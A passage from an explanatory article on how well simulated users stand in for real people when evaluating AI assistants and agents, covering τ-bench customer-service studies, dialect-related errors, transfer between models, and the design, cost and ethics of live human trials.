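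| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user seldom made the mistakes that people make, so it greatly overestimated their accuracy. Training helped a lot, but for Llama the trained simulated user was only slightly better than the simplest method, which needs no simulated user.

### Customer service

Developers often use simulated users to test agents that carry out tasks. In *τ-bench*, a widely used test, the agent works for an airline or an online shop. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent has to find the order, follow the shop's rules and update its database correctly.

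In 2026, two groups replaced the simulated customers with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the US play the customer in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They repeated the tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time.

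The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and zip code when the agent asked for identification, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, gave details without being asked, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Only 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

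The true gap may be larger. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which a language model judged that the person had played the role properly and answered the survey carefully. This filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove confused ones, and real customers are sometimes confused.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. They selected 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level was its success rate over five runs with the simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. They measured the simulation's error as

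calibration error = Σ *w* × |success with people − success with simulated customers|,

where the sum runs over the six levels and *w* is the share of human conversations at each level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

The simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people in the US. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them.

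The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first result. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. The agent may therefore have failed some of the hardest tasks by chance, and would have done better on them in any new test. The second result is based on only three tasks, but it is harder to explain this way. The average success rate over all the shopping tasks was 68%, so a repeat would be more likely to raise the 60% than to lower it.

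The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Averaged over the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with the simulated customer and 45% with people in the US, so here too the simulation was too optimistic overall. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty level, which gave the hardest tasks more weight than they have in the full benchmark. The simulation underestimated success on those tasks, and the extra weight meant that this canceled out more of its overestimates on the others. The studies also used different agents, which may explain some of the difference.

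The studies differ more on the size of the error. Zhou and colleagues, who used a similar measure, found an error of 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer, little more than the 8.1 points they found when comparing groups of people with each other. A simulated customer can therefore write very differently from people and still give roughly the right success rate. This may be enough for a developer who needs only the success rate, but not for one who wants to know what to fix.

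Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who was responsible for each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was to blame in 49% of cases and the customer alone in 40%. With real customers, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend more time correcting the agent's mistakes and less time helping it cope with customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

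### Differences between speakers of English

The simulation's errors also depended on who the customers were. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who said they mostly spoke Standard American English with Black Americans who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
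|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated success rate of 50% nearly matched the real rate for speakers of Standard American English but was about 11 percentage points too high for speakers of AAVE. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of the time with AAVE speakers, though there were only 22 AAVE speakers in this age group.

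The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But the groups differed in race as well as dialect, and perhaps in ways the researchers didn't measure, so the way people wrote may not be the whole explanation. Differences in success between the countries were small enough to be due to chance.

Changing the simulated customer's instructions reduced the error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, while the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6.

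Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people did. The error in its success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

### Training on other people's conversations

Careful instructions may have limited effect because companies train language models to be clear, thorough and cooperative, and many users are none of these. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI also used. GPT-4o succeeded at coding and math problems 74.6% of the time with a simulated user based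 on GPT-4o and 57.4% of the time with UserLM-8b.

A simulated user who explains the problem badly enough can make any assistant fail, so a lower score for the assistant does not necessarily mean the simulation is more realistic. On τ-bench, where human results are also available, the agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8b's difficulty in following instructions for a complicated role. It sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. On their overall scale of resemblance to people, UserLM-8b scored 62 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 71, and people compared with each other scored 93.

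Training on real conversations helped in ChatBench, where the simulated user faced new questions of a familiar kind, but UserLM-8b did not generalize well to customer service. Learned traffic models have a similar weakness, since their simulated drivers can closely resemble recorded ones but still react badly to an unfamiliar car.

### From one model to the next

Suppose that a simulated user matches people perfectly when both talk to model A. This shows that

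P(simulated response | model A) = P(human response | model A).

To test model B, a developer needs the simulated user to respond to B as people would. If model A asks one question at a time, people and the simulated user may both answer every question. If B asks six questions in one message, the simulated user may answer all six while people answer only the first two. The developer could not detect this difference from conversations with A, however many they collected.

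A simulated user can be inaccurate and still rank two models correctly, as long as it is equally inaccurate for both. If its error is the simulated success rate minus the human one, then

simulated lead of B over A = human lead of B over A + (error for B − error for A).

Suppose people succeed 70% of the time with model A and 65% with model B. A simulated user that overestimates A by 5 points and B by 15 gives scores of 75% and 80%, so the worse model appears better. This could easily happen if B learned to suit simulated users by training with them.

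The existing comparisons provide little evidence of how these errors change between models. Chang and colleagues tested their trained user on new questions, but with the same two models that appeared in its training data. Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent and five of the simulated customers. The ranking of these customers by resemblance to people stayed largely the same. But all the human conversations were with GPT-5.2, so, as the researchers acknowledge, this result doesn't show that people would behave the same way with a different agent.

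In the experiment with image generators, Jahani and colleagues also ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 on the older DALL-E 2. There, these prompts worked no better than those written for DALL-E 2, although they had accounted for about half of DALL-E 3's gain over the older model. People had learned to write prompts that suited the model they were using. This is some evidence that a simulated user trained on one group's prompts would misrepresent the other group.

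A better check would use human conversations with several models. Researchers could train the simulated user on conversations with all but one model, predict how people would do with the model left out, and repeat this for each model. The average error would roughly estimate the error for a new model, if that model is no more unusual than the others. This check would still cover only people's immediate reactions, because participants in these studies typically used the agent for only one session.

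### Designing a live test

A live test avoids these problems if it measures the right thing on the right people. For a medical assistant, a sound design would be as follows:

1. Before the test, choose an outcome that matters to people, such as whether they seek the right care. A model's success in naming the illness is a poor substitute, as the British trial showed.
2. Assign people at random to the new agent, the current one, or whatever they would otherwise use.
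3. Give them the actual agent, with the same instructions, tools and screen layout that it will have after release, and don't change it during the test.
4. Continue until people's habits have settled, which took more than a year in some of the advertising experiments. A daily comparison with newcomers, like Google's, can show when that has happened.
5. Count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who stop using the agent. Otherwise an agent could appear to improve simply by driving away the people it served badly.

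The group without the agent is easy to leave out, but it can change the conclusion. Without it, Bean and colleagues would have known that people using the models did worse than the models alone, but not that those people would have done at least as well with a search engine.

The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, each group needs about

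*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people, where *p* is the average success rate. If 43% of people choose the right level of care, a test needs about 1,570 people per group to detect a 5-point improvement. The British trial had 600 answers per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points. A smaller benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

Detecting rare harms requires far larger tests. To detect a rise in serious mistakes from one in 1,000 people to two in 1,000, a test would need about 24,000 people in each group.

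### Costs and ethical limits

Short tests with paid volunteers are cheap. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all. Chang and colleagues paid $5 plus bonuses, or around $4,000 for the 650 people in their main study. These figures exclude the researchers' time and the recruitment site's fees.

Measuring what happens to people with real symptoms takes more time and labor. Breda and colleagues ran their study for about ten months, and clinicians spent over 250 hours reviewing 517 of the cases.

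Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. If the tester picks those tasks at random, the human results can also correct the simulated ones:

estimated success with people = simulated success on all tasks + average of (human − simulated) on the repeated tasks.

If an agent succeeds 78% of the time in simulation but does 12 percentage points worse on the tasks repeated with people, its estimated success rate with people is 66%. This correction applies only to that agent, so the next agent needs a new human sample, though the sample can be much smaller than a full live test.

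The main ethical difficulty is that a test is most informative where the agent might do harm. It would be wrong to randomly assign people with chest pain to a model that may tell them to stay at home. Bean and colleagues avoided this by using imaginary illnesses, but their participants didn't feel the fear or urgency of a real emergency, which might have changed how carefully they described their symptoms. They recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after a model succeeds with imaginary cases.

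Breda and colleagues studied real symptoms. Participants gave informed consent, and the researchers did not pass the agent's suggestions to anyone's doctor. For a riskier agent, testers could begin with a few people, have a clinician check urgent advice before anyone acts on it, and decide in advance how many serious errors would end the test. This review would protect participants but also change what is being tested, because people would never experience the consequences of the agent's worst advice.

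Simulated users are useful before a model is tested with real people. If a model gives dangerous advice even to a simulated patient who describes every symptom clearly, there is no reason to try it on people. But a model that does well with such a patient may still fail someone who forgets to mention that the headache was sudden.

The risks of a live test have to be weighed against those of releasing the agent without one. Such a release still exposes people to the agent, usually many more of them, and without a comparison group the company may never find out whether the agent harmed them.

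Consent is harder to obtain when an agent affects people who aren't using it. A pedestrian, unlike a patient trying a medical assistant, cannot agree in advance to encounter an experimental car. For such agents, testers can use driving simulators and closed tracks with volunteers, then put a trained safety driver in the car on public roads. The safety driver will take over in some of the most dangerous encounters, so the test cannot show how those would have ended without intervention.
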